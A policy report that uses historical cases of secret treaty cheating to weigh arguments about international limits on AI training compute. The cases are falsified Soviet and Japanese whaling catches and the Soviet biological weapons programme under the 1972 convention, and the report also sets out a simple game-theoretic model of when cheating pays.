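# Secret treaty violations of the past and what they imply for limits on AI

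## What secret cheating is and why it matters to a treaty

Covert defection is the secret violation of an international agreement by a party that still claims to comply. Diplomats and scholars have worked on the problem since the first nuclear arms control talks of the 1950s. It has come up again in the debate over binding limits on artificial intelligence (AI), such as a cap on the computing a developer may use to train one model. Opponents of such limits point out that states have secretly broken treaties before, and argue that they would do so again. The strength of that argument depends on what happened in the earlier cases and on how closely AI resembles the whales, pathogens, radars and uranium that those treaties covered.

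### Secret breach and other kinds of failure

Most of the ways a treaty can fail involve no secret. A state can openly withdraw, as North Korea did from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in January 2003. Russia suspended New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, calls the suspension illegal, but it was public, so the United States could choose how to respond, and it kept to the treaty's limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. An open withdrawal may also follow a hidden breach. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the same institute, recounts that the United States learned of a clandestine North Korean enrichment programme only months before North Korea withdrew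 from the NPT.

In a disputed interpretation, the parties disagree about what the text forbids. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990 the United States found out that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had some. None of these countries belonged to the treaty, so it was unclear whether Moscow had violated it (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The case borders on covert defection, because Washington had not known about those missiles.

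An accidental breach happens when a government means to comply but someone under it does not. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an American example. In 1975 it emerged that researchers at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept samples of biological toxins, although President Nixon had ordered all such stocks destroyed. Commanders in the field who do not know a treaty's details can cause smaller breaches, according to a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists. International law has a separate term, "material breach", for violations that affect a treaty's object and purpose.

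A false alarm is a finding or belief that a state is cheating when it is not. SIPRI's "strong candidate" for a false alarm was the American charge that the Soviet Union and its allies had used a toxic "yellow rain" in Indochina and Afghanistan. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, writes that the episode led many American allies to doubt Washington's later evidence against other states.

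### How parties check on one another

Verification is how parties judge whether others are keeping an agreement. Under the 1991 START treaty, for instance, American inspectors could examine a deployed Russian missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than Russia had listed. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) describes the final judgment as essentially political, since leaders must decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation and whether the violation matters.

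Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For example, an inspector might count the fuel rods in a reactor's storage pond and compare the total with the operator's records. This works at a declared site, which is one the state has reported to inspectors. If the state also enriches uranium in a workshop it never reported, that workshop is an undeclared site, and an audit of the declared reactor's records may not reveal it.

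National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to monitor another state's compliance, such as satellites that photograph missile silos. A state can use them without the other state's permission, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection to satellite photography in 1963. The phrase entered treaty language with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The American and Soviet negotiators never defined it, partly because Washington did not want to list its more secret sensors. But the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's systems or deliberately hide things from them.

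A satellite image may show a building but not what it is used for. Challenge inspections can help, because they let one party request an inspection of a suspect site whether or not the other party has declared it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a government that suspected a neighbour of making nerve agent in a fertiliser plant could ask the treaty's inspectors to inspect it.

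### When cheating pays

Game theorists have modelled this contest since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. The basic calculation needs three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the others catch a cheater in time to do something about it, *G* the cheater's gain if they do not, and *L* its loss if they do. Set the value of honest compliance at zero. Cheating then pays when

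(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

In other words, a state complies when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold in different notation. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how each term affects the result.

| Situation | *p* | *G* | *L* | (1 − *p*)*G* | *pL* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | comply |
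| Weaker inspection | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | cheat |
| Larger prize | 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 12 | 6 | cheat |
| Lighter penalty | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | cheat |
| Larger prize, heavier penalty | 0.6 | 30 | 40 | 12 | 24 | comply |

A larger prize therefore does not by itself make a treaty fail. With *G* at 30 and *L* at 10, inspectors would need more than a 75 per cent chance of catching the cheater in time. Raising *L* to 40 lowers that to about 43 per cent.

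Suspicion raises *G*. Suppose a one-sided lead is worth 10 to a state, but being the only honest party while a rival cheats would harm it by 30. Secret cheating is then worth 10 if the state is sure that its rival is honest, and 30, the harm it avoids, if it is sure that the rival is cheating. If it sees a 25 per cent chance that the rival is cheating, *G* is 15, and with *p* at 0.6 and *L* at 10 the two sides of the inequality are equal. Any further distrust tips the state into cheating, though it has no wish to get ahead and the inspections have not changed. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A widely believed prediction of cheating can therefore help to bring the cheating about.

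False alarms make honesty less attractive. At the table's starting point, cheating has an expected value of 4 − 6, or −2, against zero for compliance. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state three times in ten, and each accusation lowers its payoff by 8. Honesty is then worth −2.4, slightly less than cheating. Avenhaus shows that complete compliance can become unstable in such a model. An inspector certain of the other side's honesty would stop inspecting to avoid false alarms, and the other side could then cheat. In his account, an inspector can restore compliance by committing publicly and credibly to inspect at a chosen level of sensitivity, even though this will cause some false alarms.

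A weakness of the model is that a cabinet can only guess at these values, and its members may want different things. The calculation is still useful for sorting arguments, since nearly every claim about treaty cheating is about *p*, *G* or *L*.

### What happens after detection

Early arms control debate concentrated on *p*. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this was a mistake. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection does not deter anyone who expects to gain more from a violation than they would lose from the consequences. He raised the same point in the title of a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

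Iklé went through the possible penalties one by one. He thought world opinion was weak because memories are short. Political and economic sanctions might worry a cautious violator more than a bold one, and the injured country might not keep them up for fear of upsetting larger policies. He divided the remaining option, military responses, into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have stood without the treaty. Iklé saw that this is barely a penalty, and summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." In the calculation, *L* is then close to zero, so a country gains by cheating at any chance of detection *p* short of certainty, even 95 per cent.

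Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. They also hurt the injured state that imposes them, which must accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms race. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice". A potential cheater will ask whether its rivals are willing to make that sacrifice, so *L* depends on their resolve as well as their strength.

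Later experience mostly supports his pessimism. In 2001, Roberts counted many more tools for enforcing treaties than had existed in 1961, but few cases in which they had restored compliance without a change of regime. Treaties with many members have a further problem, he noted, because a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours, and distant members then have little reason to make sacrifices over it. Middle Eastern parties to the NPT showed only limited interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian parties showed little interest in Iraq's. Koch and her co-authors compared four cases of violation and found that in three of them the violator cared far more about continuing than the enforcers did about stopping it. They chose only cases in which a violation had occurred, so their comparison cannot show how often the prospect of punishment deters states from cheating.

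### Which violations matter

No inspection system finds every violation, so governments have had to decide which ones they can tolerate missing. The usual test is whether the system would catch a militarily significant violation, one large enough to change the balance of power before others can respond. Woolf writes that during the 1970s the US government regarded a treaty as "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting such violations in time to offset them. Detection lag, the time from the start of a violation to its exposure, therefore matters as much as the violation's size. A lag of years may do little harm if the violation grows slowly and the response takes only months.

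Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense under President Carter, defended the SALT II missile treaty on these grounds, telling the Senate that a "double bind" deterred Soviet cheating. A violation small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and one large enough to matter would be seen in time, so *p* and *G* rise together. This was plausible at the missile levels of the 1970s, because a few extra missiles would not have mattered and several hundred would have needed factories, crews and transport that were hard to hide.

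The Reagan administration rejected the standard as too lax. Its officials argued that the Soviet Union might break provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that tolerating such breaches was politically damaging. They asked for "effective" verification that could also catch lesser breaches. SIPRI objected that looking for every small breach inevitably produces more false alarms. It also dismissed the critics' remark that nobody had ever found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden, which is true by definition and so is not evidence of anything. In 1985 it proposed a different working hypothesis, that the greater a violation's military significance, the less likely it is to stay secret. The extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme and of Iraq's nuclear programme came to light later, and both cast doubt on the hypothesis.

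### The argument from past cheating

In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that treaties had failed to deter Soviet violations and that those violations were often militarily significant. People now make a version of this argument about AI.

1. States have secretly broken binding limits that they had accepted.
2. Exposing them took years.
3. AI offers a cheater a larger gain than the earlier violations did.
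4. A forbidden AI project is easier to hide than the earlier violations were.
5. States should therefore expect secret cheating on any limits on AI.
6. They should therefore refuse such limits.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical, and this report tests them against four cases. Soviet whaling fleets killed many more whales than their government reported to the International Whaling Commission. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. It also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Iraq, an NPT member under IAEA safeguards, worked in secret towards a nuclear weapon until the Gulf War of 1991.

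Premises 3 and 4 are about AI, so Soviet and Iraqi history cannot establish them. Together they deny Brown's double bind, since they describe a violation that is both decisive and easy to conceal. Specialists dispute the claim about concealment. A training run, the computation that produces an advanced model, currently needs thousands of specialised chips and enough power and cooling to run them. Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), concludes that suitable preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to levels that nuclear arms control has managed. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, agrees that a large run is fairly visible, but warns that a developer could spread it across firms or countries, and that better algorithms could get more from a permitted amount of computing. He also writes that inspectors who discover a run after the developer has trained and copied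 the model have "information, not a warning", so they have not discovered it in time. The size of the gain, *G*, depends largely on whether a lead in AI would last, which Daley leaves open.

None of the four premises is directly about *L*. Someone could accept them all and still argue that a heavy enough penalty would keep most states from cheating. Given Iklé's argument, though, they would also have to explain who would impose the penalty and what the enforcer would lose by doing so.

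The step from 5 to 6 needs its own support, because a treaty that some parties break may still serve the others better than no treaty. Even Koch and her co-authors, who would amend Reagan's "trust but verify" to "verify but still don't trust", write that states will inevitably violate some agreements that are hard to verify, but that such agreements may be worth having anyway for the norms they set. Their example is the Biological Weapons Convention.

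## Falsified Soviet whaling catches, 1948 to 1994

Soviet whaling is the earliest of the four cases and the only nonmilitary one. For about three decades, Soviet fleets killed protected and undersized whales, exceeded their quotas and sent false figures to the body that regulated whaling. They also secretly kept accurate records, so biologists can compare the reported catch with the real one, often season by season. International observers joined the ships in 1972, near the end of this period, so the case offers a rough test of what inspection changes.

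### What the convention limited

The Soviet Union was one of fifteen countries that signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946. The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets the detailed rules. According to *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), by the biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham, these rules at various times limited the total catch and the whaling season, closed some areas, set minimum lengths, and banned killing calves, nursing females and certain species. For example, whalers could not take right whales at all, and for years a sperm whale had to be at least 11.6 metres long.

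The IWC counted the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The unit dated from the early 1930s, when it was meant to limit the supply of whale oil, and it did not reflect which species were running out. The convention barred the IWC from dividing the total among countries, so the five main whaling nations divided it themselves in a 1962 agreement that gave the Soviet Union 20 per cent.

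Each government reported its own catches to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, including the species, sex and length of the whales and where they were killed. It also had to place a national inspector on each factory ship, a large vessel where crews butchered whales caught by smaller boats. The ministry that ran the Soviet whaling industry also employed its inspectors. They received production bonuses, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). Governments could report infractions by their own whalers, but the IWC had no procedure for reporting anyone else's.

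### How the fleets falsified their catches

The illegal catches began in the Antarctic in the 1948–49 season. The Soviet factory ship *Slava* had already worked there for two seasons, but with Norwegians aboard. Ivashchenko and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists.

The original records were accurate. When a catcher killed a whale, someone on board filled in one side of a form called a "whale passport" with the species, time and position. On the factory ship, scientists filled in the other side with the whale's sex and length, and noted whether a female was pregnant or producing milk. A seaman also recorded the whale in a journal.

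Every day or week, the inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the data. They deleted calves, nursing mothers and whales from closed waters. They also deleted protected animals or replaced them with legal species, and the replacements helped to explain the oil and meat on board. If a whale was slightly below the legal length, they might add half a metre or a metre to its recorded length. This distorted the production figures, which the fleets calculated from a standard table of lengths and weights. To compensate, they sometimes reduced the recorded length of a large whale. A 1967 inspectors' report from the fleet *Dalniy Vostok* describes a blue whale entered as a fin whale and a right whale entered as two humpbacks.

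At the end of the season they edited the whole set again, leaving in a few infractions to make it look realistic. The figures then went to the Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow, which had to make sure the fleets' combined total stayed within the Soviet quota before reporting to the Bureau.

The government classified the true figures as secret, along with any doctoral dissertation that used them. Research institutes burned the passports after a few months, once scientists had finished with them. In foreign ports, crew members went ashore in groups of three or four that included an officer or a Communist Party member. On the voyage home, they were told how to answer questions about the catch.

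Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist who joined the factory ship *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in 1964, discovered the falsification with the first whale he saw. Clapham and Ivashchenko recount in *A Whale of a Deception* that he correctly identified it as a Bryde's whale, a warm-water species. The fleet had killed it in the Gulf of Aden, but the senior biologist logged it as a sei whale on the orders of the KGB officer aboard. Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic, the only place the fleet was supposed to be hunting. Mikhalev and some colleagues later complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months.

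### How many whales the Soviet Union hid

Ivashchenko and Clapham put the worldwide Soviet catch at 534,119 whales, of which the Soviet Union never reported 178,726, about a third, to the IWC. Most of the unreported catch came from the Antarctic. The figures come mostly from the fleets' own records. The main exception is the North Pacific, where the true sperm whale figures for some years are missing, and *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* fills the gap with an estimate of 5,600 animals.

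| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | +46,011 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | +41,313 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | +32,826 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | +26,326 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | +9,384 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 | +3,364 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | −7,971 |
| All species, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 | +152,568 |

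The fin whale row shows more whales reported than caught. Fin whales were usually legal to catch, so the fleets invented fin whale catches to replace catches they could not report. The difference between the overall reported and actual totals therefore understates the falsification, because each invented catch offsets a hidden one.

Soviet cheating on humpback limits grew quickly. The IWC set a combined limit of 1,250 humpbacks for all countries' Antarctic fleets in 1949, cut the season to three days in 1952 and banned the hunt throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1963. *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union*, by Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, gives the true Soviet catch for each season. *Slava* took fewer than 1,000 humpbacks a season before 1957, then 2,235 in 1957–58 and 4,039 the year after. The much larger *Sovetskaya Ukraina* joined it in 1959.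 Soviet fleets killed 12,945 humpbacks in 1959–60 and 12,529 in 1960–61, and these two seasons together made up more than half of their total from 1947 to 1973.

### Why the ministry cheated

Soviet planners gave each fleet monthly and annual production targets. Crews earned a 25 per cent bonus for meeting a target and 60 per cent for beating it by a fifth. A good season often raised the next year's target, so whalers had to kill more to earn the same bonus. In 1961–62, for example, the fleet *Sovetskaya Rossiya* had a target of 128,500 tons and produced almost 142,000, and its target for the next season rose to 138,150.

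The planners measured output by the weight of whales caught, using rules designed for fish, which processors use almost whole. A rotten whale counted as much as a fresh one. When catches were large, crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest overboard, and sometimes discarded the entire animal after measuring it.

As whales became scarcer, legal hunting could no longer meet the targets. Inspectors on *Dalniy Vostok* reported that 73 per cent of its catch in 1966 broke the rules and that it had still missed its target. In 1968 the fleet received two telegrams from Moscow at once, one from a vice-minister objecting to the killing of undersized whales and another suggesting that 12,000 tons be added to the plan. The inspectors issued strict warnings to the captains, catches fell sharply, and the ministry then told the inspectors to help meet the target. Fines did little to discourage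 illegal whaling. On another fleet that year, the inspector recorded 869 illegally caught whales, for which the ministry imposed 91 fines totalling 1,540 roubles, less than half an average whaler's annual salary.

Mikhalev and other biologists eventually took their complaints to the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov. Mikhalev recalled that Ishkov offered to stop the illegal whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace it in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov replied that grandchildren could not remove him from his job.

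Whale products had mattered more in the 1940s, when the war had left the Soviet Union very short of fats. By the 1960s, they were mostly margarine, meat, animal feed and industrial oil, none of which gave the country an advantage over a rival. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* finds no economic logic in the whaling. Ivashchenko and Clapham are more cautious, because internal reports described the big new fleets as profitable until the late 1960s. However, it is hard to say what profit meant when the state set the prices.

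In the earlier calculation, the gain *G* was modest for the country but large for a minister and his captains. The chance of being caught in time, *p*, and the penalty, *L*, were both close to zero, so even a modest gain made cheating worthwhile. Opponents of AI limits can take this as a sign that states will cheat for a small gain. But nobody independent checked the catch until 1972, so the Soviet record before then is not evidence of how a state behaves under serious inspection.

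Officials also told doubters that everyone else was cheating. The KGB officer on *Sovetskaya Ukraina* told Mikhalev that the Japanese and the Norwegians were cheating too. This is the effect of suspicion described earlier.

### What the false figures did to quotas and whales

False reporting most clearly damaged the rules for sperm whales in the North Pacific. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized females but reported mostly males. Other IWC members therefore concluded that whalers were taking too many males. They lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres so that whalers would take more of the smaller females, which Soviet whalers had already severely depleted.

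The false data probably had less effect on the Antarctic catch limits. In the early 1960s the IWC asked three independent scientists to assess the whale populations there. They noticed that average whale length and catch per unit of hunting effort were falling steadily in other countries' data but varied erratically in the Soviet data, so they left most of the Soviet data out. Their work led the IWC to cut the limit to 9,000 units for 1963–64 and 4,500 two years later. The limit had been 15,500 in 1954, when IWC members rejected advice from its scientific committee to lower it to 14,500.

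Clapham and Ivashchenko estimate that countries other than the Soviet Union killed more than two million whales in the Southern Hemisphere during the twentieth century, and that the illegal Soviet catch came to about 5 per cent of the region's total. Honest Soviet reporting would therefore not have saved most of the whales killed there. But the illegal catch badly harmed some populations because the Soviet fleets took so many animals in a few years. New Zealand's shore stations caught 361 humpbacks in 1960, 80 in 1961 and 32 in 1962. In 1962 the station on Norfolk Island, east of Australia, caught 4 of the 170 humpbacks its quota allowed. The stations in New Zealand and eastern Australia closed, partly because of the illegal Soviet catch, and whalers who had kept to their quotas lost their livelihoods.

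A population model cited by Clapham and colleagues put eastern Australia's humpbacks at 27 to 31 per cent of their original number in 2008, and those of the Pacific islands further east at 20 to 25 per cent. Numbers off Australia were growing strongly. The North Pacific right whale has done much worse. According to NOAA Fisheries, the American government's fisheries agency, Soviet whalers killed 762 of them and reported 11. A study published in 2011 estimated that only about 30 were left in the eastern North Pacific.

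### Suspicion without an accusation

Other whaling nations had suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the rules since the early 1950s. Crews saw Soviet catchers killing whales out of season, and the British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried to organise a boycott of an IWC meeting in Moscow in protest. The size of the Soviet fleet was another clue, because by the early 1960s the country was sending four factory ships to the Antarctic to take a quota that two could easily have caught. Captain Alexei Solyanik, who commanded *Slava* and *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, told Sidney Holt, one of the three scientists, that they "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet data.

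The best evidence came from numbered steel tags that researchers had fired into whales to follow their movements. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding one tag in a sperm whale and another in a fin whale, although IWC records showed that researchers had fired both into humpbacks. The Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough had calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the reported catches could explain. In a 1965 paper he concluded that someone was killing large numbers illegally. He cited the two tags without naming the country, and nobody at the IWC followed up.

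Norwegian companies and officials discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960 but did not raise it at the IWC, because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave and make any agreement impossible. The IWC also had no penalty to impose if the charge proved true. Iklé's argument about what happens after detection is similar, but here doubts about enforcement kept others from investigating at all. They also had little idea of the scale of the cheating. Even Chittleborough was staggered when he learned the real figures.

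### The observers of 1972

Norway first proposed putting international observers on factory ships in 1954. The IWC took 17 years to accept the idea, and the Soviet Union caused much of the delay, often with Japan's help. From 1959 to 1961 it declined to discuss the scheme while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. Then it wanted to wait until all five whaling nations had ratified the 1962 agreement on quotas. At one point its commissioner said that only observers from communist countries would be acceptable on Soviet ships. IWC members agreed on draft rules in 1963, but the Soviet Union demanded a new division of the quotas first, and the draft expired unused in 1966. Members accepted a later version in 1971, and it took effect in 1972.

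Soviet whalers expected observers to reduce illegal whaling. In a secret report on the 1961–62 season, scientists on *Sovetskaya Rossiya* wrote that 60 per cent of the whales killed by Soviet Antarctic fleets were taken in violation of the rules. They predicted that international inspection would end all of these illegal kills.

In 1971–72, the last season before the international observer scheme began, the three Soviet Antarctic fleets had a quota of fewer than 1,000 blue whale units. They took 2,134, along with 11,221 sperm whales, which the unit did not cover. Ivashchenko and Clapham write that large-scale unrestricted catches ended when the observers arrived.

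Other changes account for part of this. The humpback catch is weak evidence that the observers mattered, because the Soviet catch had already fallen from 929 in 1967–68 to 2 the following season, when no observer was on board and hardly any humpbacks were left. The IWC also replaced the blue whale unit in the Antarctic with separate limits for each species in 1972, and most of the remaining Soviet fleets stopped whaling between 1975 and 1979. The sudden end of the overcatch and Moscow's long resistance to observers are stronger evidence that they mattered.

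The observers did not stop all the cheating. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. A catcher boat with an illegal whale would radio ahead to the factory ship, whose crew needed to distract the observer for only about half an hour while they cut it up. Former whalers recalled officers inviting observers to a cabin for food and vodka. *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese whaling records, notes that a single observer could not be on deck 24 hours a day.

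The choice of observers was also poor. Under an agreement, Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's fleets. The Japanese observers came from the whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time. Mikhalev and two colleagues reported in 2009 that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet had continued to falsify its minke whale catch with these observers on board, for instance by recording three whales as two larger ones. They thought other fleets had probably done the same.

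It is unclear how many whales the fleets hid in this way. The corrected Antarctic figures include almost 33,000 unreported minke whales, but the published totals cover the whole period from 1946 to 1986. If the fleets killed most of those whales after 1972, the observers were less effective than the end of the overcatch suggests.

### How the truth came out

The disclosure began in 1992, when Peter Best, a South African biologist, complained to his American colleague Robert Brownell that he had too few right whale foetuses for a study of pregnancy. Brownell mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, a whale biologist who was advising the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Yablokov offered data on several hundred foetuses. Countries had agreed in 1935 to protect right whales, so a number that large could only have come from a large illegal hunt.

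Yablokov disclosed the falsified catches in late 1993, in a speech to 1,500 scientists at a marine mammal conference in Galveston, Texas, and published the disclosure in the journal *Nature* in 1994. The editors of *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet biologist Alfred Berzin, describe the speech as a "national confession". It came about 45 years after the first illegal catches, a longer detection lag than in any of the other three cases. The Soviet Union had stopped whaling in 1987 and dissolved in 1991.

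Berzin, Mikhalev and other former Soviet biologists supplied most of the true figures. Dmitry Tormosov, who had worked as both a scientist and an inspector, had secretly saved more than 57,000 whale passports from 15 years of whaling by the fleet *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* because he thought burning them would waste good data. Because the industry was obsessed with output, the fleets had also written detailed reports on every season, and many survived in Russian archives.

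By then the IWC had stopped commercial whaling for other reasons, through a moratorium its members adopted in 1982. In 2014, Ivashchenko and Clapham wrote that the IWC's inspection arrangements had changed little in 40 years and that it still had no way to punish violators.

### Falsified Japanese catches

The Soviet records also helped to expose false Japanese figures. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compares the female sperm whales that each country took in the Southern Hemisphere before the observers arrived. The secret records of *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* list 5,536, of which 153, or 2.8 per cent, reached the legal minimum length of 11.6 metres. Japan killed 5,799 over the same period and reported that 98.5 per cent were long enough, with most lengths between 11.6 and 12 metres. Clapham and Ivashchenko consider this unrealistic, since Japanese whalers would have had to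 find 37 times as many legal females as the Soviet fleet did.

A former manager of a Japanese whaling station and the biologist Toshio Kasuya had already shown that Japan's coastal stations falsified their records of sperm and Bryde's whales, in some cases after the moratorium took effect in 1986. Another researcher estimated that Japanese factory fleets had each failed to report several hundred baleen whales. In 2011, Ivashchenko and colleagues found no sign that Japan had cheated on the Soviet scale or that its government had planned the deception. But the false figures help explain why Japan, like the Soviet Union, resisted international observers for so long.

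## The Soviet biological weapons programme under the 1972 ban

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not require members to admit outside inspectors or observers, whereas the whaling commission collected catch figures and eventually sent observers. When the Soviet Union signed the convention on 10 April 1972, its leaders had already decided to enlarge their biological weapons programme. The country broke the ban from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975. Other governments got their first strong clue from an accident in 1979 and their first full inside account from a defector in 1989.

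### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but let states develop and store them. The Soviet Union started a biological weapons programme in 1928, and the United States started one in 1943. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American programme, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next three years.

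Britain had proposed a treaty a few months before Nixon's announcement. *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Suresh, 2025) quotes Article I of the final text, in which members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes or toxins for hostile purposes. The ban depends on purpose, so someone who finds anthrax in a laboratory still has to work out what it is for. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful or protective use.

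The Soviet Union at first opposed the British plan because it wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. It changed its position in 1971, and American and Soviet negotiators settled the wording. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to the US Congress by a historian of the programme, notes that they deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. According to Suresh, Soviet officials feared that inspectors would be spies. The Americans doubted that inspectors would find a hidden programme, and they did not want limits on their own defensive research. The United States had also given up its biological weapons before the talks ended, so it had little left to trade for inspection.

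Under Article V of the convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations, and under Article VI it can take a complaint to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. The drafters had left both the chance of being caught, *p*, and the penalty, *L*, close to zero for the country that worried them most.

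### Biopreparat and the military institutes

By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was doing badly. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, suggests that this was because senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and because Soviet biology was weak. The state had weakened it by enforcing the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressing genetics from the 1930s to 1964. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, recalled that the military command had considered closing it. Some time between 1969 and 1971 the leadership decided instead to rebuild it around genetic engineering, then a new technique in Western laboratories. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971.

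In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev issued a secret decree that set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. A 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which made the cover more believable. Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the military office in charge of biological weapons. The directorate also ran three main institutes of its own, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Ministry of Defence held the weapons and most of the peacetime production plants, while Biopreparat did much of the new research and kept factories ready for wartime production.

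NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, by an American non-profit organisation that works on weapons threats, gives these estimates of staff at the programme's height:

| Organisation | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 30,000–40,000 | research, genetic engineering, reserve production |
| Ministry of Defence | about 15,000 | stockpiles, production, field tests |
| Ministry of Agriculture | about 10,000 | diseases of livestock and crops |
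| Whole programme | about 65,000 | |

NTI counts about 38 Biopreparat facilities as of 1990, some of which did only civilian work. Leitenberg estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites.

Most employees heard a cover story. In slides for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg describes an "open legend" for outsiders, that an institute did civilian research, and a "closed legend" for staff, that it worked on defence against germ attack. Officially, only people with a special clearance knew the truth. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. Domaradskij thought anyone but a child could have guessed the truth. In 1975 *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force, but did not print the article of the convention that said what it banned.

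The programme's weapons used the agents of anthrax, plague, smallpox, tularaemia and several other diseases, and its scientists later added glanders and the Marburg virus. They also tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill, strains that existing vaccines would not stop, and viruses that carried genes from other viruses. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. The stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified.

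The best-known production plant was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where the military moved its anthrax production after the Sverdlovsk accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) gives its estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The plant could have made this amount in a mobilisation for war, but the Soviet Union did not have that much in store. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such reserve plants, which together could have started making thousands of tons of various agents within a year of an order.

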